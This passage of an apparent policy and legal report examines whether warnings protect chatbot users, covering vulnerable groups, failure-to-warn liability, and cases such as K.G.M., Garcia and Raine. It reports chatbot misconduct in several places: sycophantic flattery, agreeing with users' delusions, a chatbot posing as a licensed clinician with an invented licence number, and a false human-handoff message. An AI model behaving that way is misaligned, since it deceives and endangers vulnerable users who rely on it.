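People who rely heavily on a chatbot may also have stopped seeking the help that a warning recommends. One participant in *Invisible Saboteurs*, who used AI for much of their studying, said they no longer talked to teaching assistants and professors. This person expected the chatbot to point out any mistakes. To follow advice to "check with someone you trust", such a user would have to start asking people for help again.

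### People with depression or suicidal thoughts

OpenAI estimated that many people in crisis talk to ChatGPT. Depression does not usually involve a mistaken belief about what a chatbot is, so telling depressed users that they are talking to an AI corrects little.

A risk warning may be relevant but hard to follow. A depressed person can agree that they should call a friend and still lack the energy or hope to do it. They might also give up the chatbot as a source of comfort without replacing it, much as antidepressant use fell after the boxed warning.

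Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues asked people to use AI for support, and more than half of the participants reported a mental health condition, partly because the researchers had sought such people out. This shows that a trial could recruit them. But the study did not include a warning, and the banner trial gives no separate results for people with depression, so neither study shows how people with mental health conditions would respond to a warning.

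### People with delusional beliefs

Knowing that a chatbot is artificial does little to protect people with delusions, because they may also believe that it is conscious, as many did in the accounts Morrin and colleagues analysed. Those who have lost insight into their condition would struggle to see that a warning applied to them.

A warning would have a better chance of working before the belief took hold. A person who has recovered from psychosis might recognize themselves in a sentence such as "If you have had a psychotic episode, ask your doctor about using this chatbot," but might reject it during another episode. This is only a reasonable guess, because the case reports and chat logs describe people who came to harm but do not test a warning. The findings on past injuries are mixed, so people who have been ill before may not all be more careful.

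### Casual users

The clearest evidence that people heed chatbot warnings comes from users with little attachment to the chatbot. Participants in the banner trial, who were new to the chatbot and presumably knew it was an AI, trusted it less after seeing the stronger banners.

Some users take precautions beyond those in any warning banner. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* analysed online discussions about flattery and found that about 8 percent concerned instructions to make the chatbot less sycophantic. Some people had learned to ask questions without hinting at the answer they wanted. Others skipped the flattering parts of replies or moved to a different chatbot. People who write about flattery online are probably more motivated than most to counter it, and *Invisible Saboteurs* found that this motivation varied among users who noticed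 flattery.

The start of use may be the best time to reach people. Conzola describes a survey of 110 women about warnings of toxic shock syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness associated with tampons. Women were more likely to notice the warning if it was there when they first used tampons than if they came across it after switching types. A warning at sign-up could reach chatbot users before they have spent months using the chatbot without harm.

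But some casual users start using chatbots more often. In the five-week study, 56 percent of the people asked to use AI for emotional support had previously used it no more than once a week. A warning about dependence could seem irrelevant to such users at sign-up and be forgotten by the time they needed it. A company could show the warning again when a person's use rose sharply.

### When harm is concentrated among a few users

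If casual users cut down and heavy users do not, a warning can reduce average use while preventing very little harm. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 users of an imaginary companion app. Of these, 900 are casual users who chat for 20 minutes a day, and 100 are heavy users who chat for two hours. Without a warning, 20 people become seriously dependent within a year, 18 of them heavy users. People who heed the warning reduce their use by a quarter, and their risk of dependence also falls by a quarter.

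| | No warning | Only casual users heed it | Only heavy users heed it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Daily minutes, casual users | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Daily minutes, heavy users | 120 | 120 | 90 |
| Average daily minutes, all users | 30 | 25.5 | 27 |
| Expected cases, casual users | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Expected cases, heavy users | 18 | 18 | 13.5 |
| Expected cases, all users | 20 | 19.5 | 15.5 |

In this example, casual users account for 60 percent of the chatting but only 10 percent of the cases of dependence. If they are the only ones who respond to a warning, average use falls by 15 percent and cases fall by 2.5 percent. A warning that changes only heavy users' behaviour reduces average use by 10 percent but cases by 22.5 percent. A company that chose between these warnings by looking at average use would pick the first, which prevents fewer cases.

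Real harm may be less concentrated among heavy users than in this example, and cutting use by a quarter may not cut the risk by a quarter. Still, the example shows why trials should report results separately for heavy users or recruit them specifically. A trial would need about 1,000 people per group to detect the fall from 18 to 13.5 percent among heavy users, but about 13,500 to detect the same benefit among all users, because most of them would have had little risk to begin with.

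### Do warnings to parents change supervision?

A parent could step in when a teenager ignores a warning. Most respondents in the survey the Surgeon General cited said a warning would lead them to limit or monitor their children's social media use, but that was only a stated intention.

Since 2000, most new American televisions have had to include a V-chip, which lets parents block programmes by content rating. Later surveys found that most parents had never used it. This suggests that giving parents information and a tool is often not enough to make them use the tool. It does not prove that parents ignored the ratings, because some may have supervised their children in other ways, such as by watching with them.

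Parents may also misjudge how well they understand a chatbot. In research that Conzola cites, people's sense of familiarity with a product correlated at only 0.28 with the time they had spent in contact with it. A father who uses ChatGPT at work might feel he understands his daughter's companion app without ever having opened it. A specific warning, such as one that the app may encourage a child to keep secrets from friends and family, would give him more reason to look at the app than a statement that it "may not be suitable for some minors".

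None of this shows whether a warning would make parents supervise chatbot use more closely. A company could test this by sending a warning to a random half of the parents with linked accounts, then comparing how many in each half changed the settings and whether their children's use changed. Settings alone would be an incomplete measure, since a parent might talk to the child instead, and a child might open a second account.

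Children will often see the same warning as their parents, for instance on an app store page. This is another reason to prefer a plain description to a stern warning.

Default limits depend less on whether parents respond than warnings do. The V-chip did nothing until a parent switched it on. California's upcoming time limits for children will apply unless a parent changes them, so they will stay in place even if a parent never reads the warning.

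## When is a company liable for not warning?

A person who sues a company for failing to warn must usually show that a warning would have made a difference. So courts may have to decide whether a warning would have led particular parents to supervise their child's chatbot use more closely. State law governs most of these claims, so the details vary.

### What the injured person has to prove

A failure-to-warn claim can rest on negligence or strict liability. A company is negligent if it did not behave as a reasonable company would have. Under strict liability, even a careful company may have to pay if its product was defective. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* lists three grounds for strict liability in modern law: a defective design, a manufacturing fault and a failure to warn.

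Many courts take guidance from the Restatements, summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 2(c) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a missing or inadequate warning makes a product defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks and leaving them out made the product "not reasonably safe".

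This test makes strict liability similar to negligence, because both depend on what was foreseeable and reasonable. California distinguishes the two more sharply. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), its Supreme Court held that strict liability covers risks that were known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available at the time, even if a reasonable company might have decided not to warn.

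The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), from the social media case *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*, breaks a negligence claim into questions for the jury. The table gives shortened versions of these questions and what the two sides would probably argue about if the product were a chatbot.

| Question for the jury | Likely dispute about a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Should the company have known that its product was likely to be dangerous to a minor using it in a foreseeable way? | What research and complaints had revealed before the injury |
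| Should it have known that users would not realize the danger? | Whether people already know that chatbots flatter users or encourage dependence |
| Did it fail to warn adequately? | Whether an identity notice or a line in the terms of service is enough |
| Would a reasonable company have warned? | What competitors did, and whether a warning might upset some users |
| Was the failure a substantial factor in causing harm? | Whether the user or a parent would have acted on a warning |

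The date of the injury matters, because a company doesn't have to warn about a risk that nobody could have known about. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* cites an estimate, released by OpenAI in October 2025, that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's active users, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. As evidence that the risk was known, the estimate will be more useful to someone injured in 2026 than to the family of someone who died before OpenAI released it.

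A company that studies harm among its users gives future plaintiffs evidence of what it knew. But it can't escape liability by avoiding such research, since it can also be liable for not warning about risks it should have known about.

Companies generally do not have to warn about obvious dangers. Most people who use an AI companion know that it is an AI, so a missing identity notice would rarely support a claim unless a statute required it. A failure to warn about sycophancy would support a stronger claim, because many novices do not recognize it. But as more people read about delusions and dependence, companies will find it easier to argue that the public already knew about these dangers.

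The warning normally has to reach the user, though drug makers can often warn the prescribing doctor instead. The plaintiff must also have suffered an injury that the law compensates. Death or a psychotic episode would qualify, but regret about hours spent chatting probably would not.

### The heeding presumption

Research on whether warnings work is most relevant to causation. The plaintiff has to show that someone would have read and followed an adequate warning, and that this would have prevented or reduced the injury. Many states help the plaintiff with a heeding presumption, which means the court assumes that the plaintiff would have read and followed the warning unless the company produces evidence to the contrary.

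The presumption that a user would have heeded a warning grew out of a rule that protected companies. Under comment j to section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a seller who gives a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded". In *Technical Chemical Co. v. Jacobs* (1972), the Texas Supreme Court applied the same assumption in favour of injured users when the company had given no warning. The company could still rebut it, for example by showing that the user was illiterate, drunk or careless.

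Massachusetts, Missouri, New Jersey and Oklahoma are among the states that have adopted some version of the presumption. New Jersey's Supreme Court justified it largely on policy grounds in *Coffman v. Keene Corp.* (1993), an asbestos case. The presumption encourages companies to warn and saves juries from speculating about what a worker would have done years earlier.

Alabama, Connecticut, Montana and Nevada leave the burden of proof on the plaintiff, and courts applying California law generally do the same. In *Riley v. American Honda* (1993), Montana's Supreme Court reasoned that warnings are everywhere and that people often ignore them or don't read them. In *Viguers v. Philip Morris* (2003), a Pennsylvania appeals court refused to extend to smokers a presumption that the state's courts had allowed for workers exposed to asbestos, who had little choice about their exposure. A company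 could argue that people who use AI companions, like smokers, choose to do so.

The research supports Montana's description of how people behave. Chrome users clicked past most warnings about a website's identity, and the identity banner on a sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect. New Jersey's policy argument can still hold, because it does not depend on most people obeying warnings.

Suppose a chatbot injures 100 people and a warning would have prevented ten of the injuries, but nobody can tell which ten. A plaintiff in a civil case has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true. Each of the 100 can show only a 10 percent chance that the warning would have helped, so all of them lose. If the court applies a heeding presumption and the company can't rebut it, all 100 can win on this point, including the 90 whom the warning would not have helped.

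The company therefore pays for 10 too few injuries under one rule and 90 too many under the other. Real warnings may help an even smaller share of people, as pictures on cigarette packs seem to have done. A warning can be worth giving even though it probably would not have helped any particular plaintiff.

A company could have an expert witness present the chatbot experiments as evidence that a warning would have failed. The banner trial by Ibrahim and colleagues would be an obvious choice, but the plaintiff could reply that it did not measure injuries and that warnings worked better in the political persuasion experiments.

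The plaintiff could also propose a better warning than the ones researchers have tested. The legal question is what an adequate warning would have done, and evidence that an identity notice fails does not show that a specific message about dependence would have failed too. Average results are also weak evidence of how a person with an unusual history would have responded. Someone who had given up alcohol after a doctor's warning, for example, might have taken a warning about a chatbot just as seriously.

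A company that argues that users ignore warnings takes a risk, because a jury that accepts the argument may conclude that the company should have made the chatbot itself safer.

### *Garcia*: is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies only to products, so the federal judge in Florida hearing *Garcia v. Character Technologies* first had to decide whether a chatbot app was one. On May 21, 2025, the judge rejected the company's argument that its app was software rather than a tangible good. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the order, which treats the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

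This distinction should help people who sue over a missing general warning, such as a sign-up notice about dependence, because that warning concerns the app as a whole. A claim that a particular reply needed a warning is harder to separate from the ideas in that reply, so a company could argue that product law doesn't cover it. Negligence claims avoid this problem because they require a duty of care but not a product.

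The judge also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. Most of the mother's claims went forward, including failure to warn. But a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether the company's notices were inadequate or whether better ones would have saved her son.

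Character.AI and Google settled with five families in January 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff, so no jury will decide those questions in *Garcia*. Other plaintiffs can still use the ruling, but one trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

### *K.G.M.*: a jury decides that a warning was missing

A jury decided a failure-to-warn claim in *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian, said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. She testified that she withdrew from friends and family and developed depression and body dysmorphia, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Her lawyers blamed design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay rather than other users' posts. TikTok and Snapchat settled before the trial.

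Both companies argued that no warning could have changed how K.G.M. used social media (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Judge Carolyn Kuhl had already considered this causation argument in November 2025, when the companies asked for judgment without a trial. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), she notes Meta's point that K.G.M. had not read Instagram's terms of service before opening her accounts.

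Kuhl did not think this defeated the claim, because K.G.M.'s expert had recommended "large" and "prominently placed" warnings, not ones hidden in the terms. No one disputed, either, that K.G.M. and her mother had never seen a warning about Instagram's safety. A company that hides its warning may therefore gain little by showing that the user never read it.

Most of the evidence that a warning would have mattered came from the mother. She had learned of the dangers from the television programme *60 Minutes*, long after her daughter started using the apps. She testified that if she had known earlier, she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone". Kuhl ruled that the jury should decide whether a warning would have prevented the harm.

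A researcher would treat this testimony cautiously, because the mother was describing, after her daughter had been hurt, what she would have done years earlier. The V-chip's history also suggests that many parents do not use the controls they have. But a survey of parents could not show what this mother would have done, and the companies had a chance to challenge her account at trial. Courts can accept evidence about one family that would be far too weak to support a general claim about warnings.

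On March 25, 2026, the jury found that both companies were negligent and had failed to warn. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages were $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Meta is responsible for 70 percent of the total, or $4.2 million.

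A company can be liable if its negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, even when other things contributed (Thomson Reuters, 2026). K.G.M. therefore did not have to prove that social media was the only cause of her condition. The companies had pointed to abuse recorded in her medical records and to her therapist's notes, which never identified social media as a factor. A lonely chatbot user with a history of depression could rely on the same rule.

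The jury found that careless design and the failure to warn had each been a substantial factor, but it awarded a single sum in compensation, so the verdict does not show how much the missing warning cost the companies. The jury might have awarded the same amount for the design alone. Michigan Public describes the verdict as treating social media apps as defective products, but the questions on the form were about negligence, so the jury did not decide a strict-liability claim.

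The companies then asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, but she refused on June 9, 2026. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that she again rejected their defence under Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what users post. She reasoned that the law did not cover the companies' own design choices.

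Kuhl also upheld the finding on warnings. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from the plaintiff's lawyers at Social Media Victims Law Center, quotes her conclusion that "Meta never provided adequate warnings regarding the harms posed to minor users". Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). No appeal ruling appears to have followed by December 2026, so a higher court could still reverse the result.

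The verdict could affect settlements in the roughly 2,000 similar suits that were pending at the time. But it can't show that a warning would have protected Meta, because in the judge's view the company had never given an adequate one.

### *Raine*, *Winters* and the other ChatGPT cases

The parents of Adam Raine filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025. They claimed defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025.

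If true, these allegations are strong evidence that the company could have recognized the danger to one user, but a failure-to-warn claim usually concerns the risk that a product poses to users in general. ArentFox Schiff notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that its guardrails can "degrade" during long conversations. A warning that the chatbot becomes less reliable in a crisis as a conversation goes on would have told most users something new, though the plaintiffs would still have to show that OpenAI knew or should have known this in time to warn users.

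The Raines also allege that adequate warnings would have let Adam's parents supervise his use and made him more sceptical of the chatbot. The banner trial gives more support to the claim that warnings would have made him more sceptical than to the idea that scepticism would have protected him. The claim about his parents resembles the evidence in *K.G.M.* and may be easier to prove.

That argument is not available in most of the other death cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces a summary of eight suits, five of them over deaths. The five people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The families of the adults will have to show what the users themselves would have done if warned, and the users cannot testify. Chat logs may help either side, because they can show how a person responded when the chatbot urged caution.

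The parents of Zane Shamblin, one of the adults, allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no human joined the conversation, according to McGuireWoods (2025). If this happened, it was worse than showing no message, because a user who expects help may not look for it elsewhere.

The complaint in *Winters v. OpenAI*, filed on July 21, 2026, alleges that ChatGPT's safety disclaimers became less frequent as the plaintiff kept using it, ArentFox Schiff reports. The plaintiff, a pastor, says that ChatGPT diagnosed him with a chronic condition and repeatedly assured him that his symptoms weren't serious. In July 2025 he suffered a near-fatal blood clot in the lungs, which his doctors attributed to long immobility. He says he had been following the chatbot's advice.

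Sharma and colleagues found that medical disclaimers almost vanished between 2022 and 2025. This makes Winters's allegation more plausible but does not confirm it, because they compared successive models answering separate questions, while he describes a change during one person's use. Researchers could test his claim by asking the same medical question at the start of a conversation and again after weeks of messages.

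Disclaimers that diminished over time could help Winters prove that OpenAI knew a caution was appropriate. On causation, however, OpenAI can argue that if he saw the early disclaimers and relied on ChatGPT anyway, more of them would have changed nothing. Winters could answer that a warning matters most when new symptoms appear, and he says the disclaimers had diminished by then.

His complaint also cites OpenAI's system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. In the card, OpenAI acknowledged the dangers of treating the model as human and relying on it emotionally, and it did so before he was injured. This is evidence of what the company knew, but weak evidence that it warned anyone, because few people read a technical document before asking a chatbot about a symptom such as dizziness.

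The cases are still at an early stage. In February 2026, a California court ordered twelve of them to be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and *Winters* later joined them. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, one over the death of a 15-year-old. None of the coordinated cases appears to have reached a verdict by December 2026.

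California courts don't usually apply the heeding presumption, which assumes that users would have obeyed a warning. If the court follows that rule in these cases, the plaintiffs will need testimony, chat logs or expert evidence to prove causation.

Liability will also depend on which risk the company failed to warn about. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause a separate wrongful-death suit against OpenAI while a related state case went ahead. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, one reason was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. A company could know that its chatbot worsened some users' despair without knowing that it might contribute to violence. A general notice that chatbots "may be harmful" would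 not obviously cover either risk.

"Duty to warn" sometimes refers to a different duty, to alert someone that a particular user is dangerous. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even if a court recognized such a duty, a pop-up telling users about the chatbot's risks would not meet it.

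### Public enforcement and deception

Governments can sue without identifying a user whom a warning would have saved. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the accusations resemble earlier state claims against Meta.

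Florida sued OpenAI in June, and Texas sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in October. The Texas suit alleges that OpenAI broke consumer protection law by releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The word "addictive" may be as hard to defend in this suit as in a required warning.

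Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed medical professionals, in one case with an invented licence number. A disclaimer elsewhere on the screen may not correct a false statement made during the conversation.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the main federal law against deceptive business practices, began an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025. It ordered seven companies to provide information, including how they tell users and parents about risks. The commission used section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry is therefore not evidence that the companies deceived people, but their answers could lead to enforcement.

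Under the commission's long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Many state laws are similar. A regulator can show that a company's safety claims were misleading without proving that a particular teenager or parent would have followed a warning. It could cite the banner trial, in which a warning about sycophancy made people less inclined to return, as evidence that such information is material.

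The awards can also be much larger. The day before the *K.G.M.* verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case brought by the state. Michigan Public reported that the jury found the company had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms. The two awards are not directly comparable, because *K.G.M.* concerned one person's injuries and the New Mexico case concerned a whole state's consumers. But a company that considers only injured users could underestimate the cost of saying that its product is safe.

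## Can a company warn a doctor or parent instead of the user?

A drug company can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctors who prescribe its product. Lawyers call this the learned intermediary doctrine, because the doctor stands between the maker and the patient and understands the risks better than the patient does. If the doctrine covered chatbots, a company might be able to warn a therapist or parent instead of the user.

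The name comes from a case that the drug company lost. Maxine Cornish took Aralen, a form of chloroquine used for arthritis, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her sight. In *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1967), which later courts usually date to 1966, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an $80,000 judgment for her. The case illustrates that doctors, like users, can miss a warning. Sterling had added the risk to a product card in 1960, but the jury heard evidence that doctors did not regularly consult these cards. Sterling did not write to all doctors until January 1963, the month after Cornish stopped taking the drug.

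Section 6(d) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* sets out the modern rule for prescription drugs and medical devices. The maker must give reasonable warnings to prescribers and other health-care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. It must warn patients directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that those providers will not be in that position.

The doctrine changes who must receive the warning but does not remove the duty to warn. If the company gives the doctor an inadequate warning, the patient can still sue the company. If the warning is adequate but the doctor never passes it on, the patient may have a malpractice claim against the doctor instead.

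Courts have given four main reasons for the rule: a company's warnings could undermine a patient's trust in the doctor, doctors can explain risks better than a leaflet, drug makers have traditionally had no good way to reach patients, and the information is often too complex for a layperson. The central idea is that a prescriber knows both the drug and the patient, and can judge whether the drug suits the patient.

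### When the maker must warn the patient directly

Mass vaccination was an early exception. In 1963 Glynn Davis took an oral polio vaccine at a community clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within 30 days he showed symptoms of polio, and remained paralysed from the waist down. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist gave out the vaccine. The company had put a warning in each 100-dose package, but neither the pharmacist nor Davis read it.

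In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the company should have made sure that warnings reached the people taking its polio vaccine, because no doctor had weighed the risks for each of them. The company argued that a risk of less than one in a million was too small to matter. The judges replied that an adult's chance of catching polio naturally was about as low, at 0.9 in a million according to an official forecast for 1962. Davis could reasonably have refused the vaccine, so he should have been given the choice.

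With oral contraceptives, a doctor was involved but had a smaller role than usual. Carole MacDonald started taking the pill in 1973, when she was 26, and had a disabling stroke three years later. The jury found that the manufacturer had adequately warned her gynaecologist but not her. In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1985), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts reinstated the verdict in her favour. It reasoned that women who take the pill are usually healthy, choose it themselves and may see the prescribing doctor only once a year. Federal rules also already required direct warnings, so they were clearly feasible.

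MacDonald had received a written warning. It mentioned abnormal blood clotting that could be fatal, and a booklet mentioned damage to the brain, but neither used the word "stroke". She testified that she would not have taken the pill if they had. The court let the jury find the warning inadequate even if it complied with federal rules. A chatbot company that warned of "effects on well-being" when it meant delusions could face a similar argument.

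Advertising led to the most disputed exception. *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (1999), a New Jersey Supreme Court case, concerned Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted in the upper arm. The plaintiffs alleged that the company had promoted it on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* without mentioning that removal could cause pain and permanent scars. The court ruled that a company that advertises a drug to patients still has some duty to warn them, even if it has warned their doctors.

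Drug companies had spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising in 1998, so it was hard for them to argue that they couldn't reach patients. The New Jersey judges also cited a 1997 survey in which only a third of 1,000 patients said their doctors had told them about dangerous side effects. But under their ruling, if an advertisement complies with FDA rules, courts presume that its warnings are adequate unless the patient can show otherwise.

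The Texas Supreme Court declined to follow New Jersey in *Centocor, Inc. v. Hamilton* (2012). Patricia Hamilton, who had Crohn's disease, received infusions of the drug Remicade. During the first infusion, a nurse showed her a video from the manufacturer. Hamilton alleged that the video exaggerated the drug's benefits and left out the risk of a lupus-like illness, which she said she later developed. She and her husband won about $4.6 million at trial.

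The Texas Supreme Court ordered that they receive nothing. Hamilton and her doctor had chosen the drug before she saw the video, so advertising had not led her to it. Her doctors already knew about the risk, and she had no evidence that a fuller warning would have changed their decision. The court did not decide what would happen if a company deliberately misled patients. By then, only one other state high court, West Virginia's, had followed New Jersey's reasoning, and at least five other jurisdictions had rejected an exception for advertising.

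The two courts disagreed about how far advertising weakens the doctor's role. This matters little for an ordinary companion app, which has no prescriber. Anyone can download Replika, whereas the Texas judges stressed that patients could not get Remicade without a prescription.

### Four kinds of chatbot

As of December 2026, no court appears to have applied the doctrine to a consumer chatbot. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) cites no such ruling. Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith, does not include the doctrine in a survey of likely defences for makers of AI health tools. The table therefore shows how the courts' reasons would probably apply to chatbots, not actual rulings.

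| Chatbot | Who decides that this person should use it? | Would a warning to someone else be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app downloaded by an adult | The user | Almost certainly not |
| Companion app used by a child | The child, a parent or both | Unsettled, but unlikely for a teenager |
| Therapy chatbot available only on prescription | A clinician, with the patient | Probably, if the clinician receives adequate information |
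| General chatbot giving drug advice | The user | Probably not |

An adult who downloads a companion app is much like someone who buys medicine off the shelf, where the warning has to reach the buyer. The company can also show the user a message at any time, which drug makers could not do for patients in the 1960s.

Some users have a therapist, but the therapist did not choose the app and may not know about it. Etkin and Joralemon cite a survey of nearly 1,700 American doctors, 29 percent of whom said that no patient had ever told them about using AI. Etkin and Joralemon recommend that clinicians ask patients whether they have used a chatbot for advice about medicines or symptoms. Psychiatrists could also ask about companion apps, and could do so better if companies told the profession about the risks. Informing psychiatrists would be a useful addition to warning users, but not a replacement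 for it.

### Parents

Courts do not appear to have decided whether a parent can be a learned intermediary for a chatbot. The closest guidance comes from cases about ordinary products, where a maker can sometimes rely on someone else to pass on a warning. In one case that the Texas Supreme Court discusses, a bottle cap flew off and hit a man in the eye. The capping machine's maker had no practical way to reach people who bought the drinks. It could rely on the bottler to warn them, but only if it had properly trained and warned the bottler.

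Texas courts ask whether the maker has reasonable assurance that its warning will reach the people in danger. They consider how dangerous the product is, what it is for, how serious the risk is and what form the warning takes. They also consider how reliable the go-between is and how hard it would be to warn every user directly. The last factor would count heavily against a chatbot company, because the company can show a warning to a child as easily as to a parent.

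The argument for relying on parents is strongest for young children. A seven-year-old may not understand a warning about dependence, but a parent who knows the child and controls the tablet can decide whether to allow the app, a little like a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug. A 16-year-old can read the warning and may have opened the account without telling anyone, so the company would have little reason to think that warning a parent was enough.

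Even attentive parents usually lack a doctor's training in the risks and cannot see the conversations. Garcia (2025), the mother who brought the *Garcia* case, testified to the US Senate that the platform had no means of notifying an adult. An alert that a child seemed to be in danger would give a parent information about that child, which a general warning at sign-up cannot do. It is uncertain whether the parent would act on either, as the history of the V-chip shows.

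The mother's testimony in *K.G.M.* helped to show that a warning to a parent could have prevented the harm. That does not establish that a company may warn the parent and leave the child unwarned.

California's coming time limits could strengthen a company's case for warning the parent instead of the user, because only a parent will be able to change them. The company could explain the risks when a parent tries to lift the limit and has a decision to make. Warning the teenager as well would still be safer, both legally and practically.

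### A chatbot on prescription

The reasons for the doctrine would apply best to a therapy chatbot that patients could get only through a clinician. A psychiatrist who knew that a patient had a history of delusions could decide against the chatbot, or prescribe it and check on the patient a week later. A banner would show every user the same warning, regardless of their history. If the chatbot were a prescription medical device, the wording of section 6(d) would cover it.

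The company would have to tell clinicians about specific dangers, such as the chatbot's tendency to agree with delusional beliefs. If a psychiatrist knew of that danger and prescribed the chatbot anyway, a patient in Texas would probably lose a failure-to-warn claim, as Hamilton did, even if the company's warning was poor. A therapist's casual recommendation would give the company a much weaker defence, because the patient could have downloaded the app without the therapist.

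Even a prescribed chatbot differs from most drugs in ways that could matter to a court. A patient might use it every night but see the clinician once a month, which would make the clinician's role more like that of MacDonald's gynaecologist. The company could also change the underlying model after the clinician had prescribed the chatbot. It would then need to tell clinicians promptly and in a form they would read, unlike the product cards for Aralen.

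Etkin and Joralemon note another objection, that a doctor may be unable to act as a real intermediary if the system's reasoning is opaque. Doctors also prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work, but clinical trials usually give them some idea of how often side effects occur. Research on chatbots has not yet produced reliable rates for delusions or self-harm, so a doctor could have little basis for a decision even if the company shared everything it knew.

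### A general chatbot that gives drug advice

Researchers asked ChatGPT whether a patient could take Paxlovid, a treatment for Covid-19, with verapamil, a heart and blood-pressure drug. ChatGPT reported no interaction, although the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Etkin and Joralemon use this example to show what can happen when patients ask a chatbot instead of a prescriber. They also cite a survey of 2,406 American adults, 21.5 percent of whom had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users, or about 7 percent of everyone surveyed, had changed their medication because of what it told them.

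The legal position depends on whether a clinician reviews the advice. If software in a hospital's records system flags a possible interaction and a doctor decides what to do, the doctrine may still protect the developer from a failure-to-warn claim. Etkin and Joralemon argue that the basis for that protection disappears if a chatbot advises the patient directly. They say it is unsettled whether strict liability, negligence or some other theory would then apply.

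Even if a doctor prescribed the drugs a patient asks about, the doctor is not an intermediary for the chatbot, because the doctor has not approved its answer and may never hear of it. Adding "ask your doctor" to the answer would not change this unless the patient actually asked. The Supreme Court of New Jersey quoted research suggesting that people often take such lines in drug advertisements as "general reassurance" that their condition is treatable, rather than as a reason to be careful.

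### Could the AI be the intermediary?

*A New Intermediary* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, raises the possibility that an AI could itself count as a learned intermediary when it takes over a doctor's role. The firm argues that courts trust doctors with warnings because doctors know more about medicines than patients do, and the same could be true of an AI. Drug makers might then need to provide their warnings in a form designed for AI systems.

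A doctor is a suitable person to warn because, besides having medical knowledge, a doctor can examine the patient, has a legal duty to explain the risks and can refuse to prescribe. A patient who is determined to get a particular drug needs an adviser who can refuse, but Etkin and Joralemon point out that language models tend to go along with illogical requests even when they have the knowledge to reject them.

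The proposal is less far-fetched than it would have been a few years ago, now that Utah lets an AI platform called Doctronic renew prescriptions for some non-controlled drugs. Etkin and Joralemon treat this as a separate case that raises its own questions about licensing and the corporate practice of medicine.

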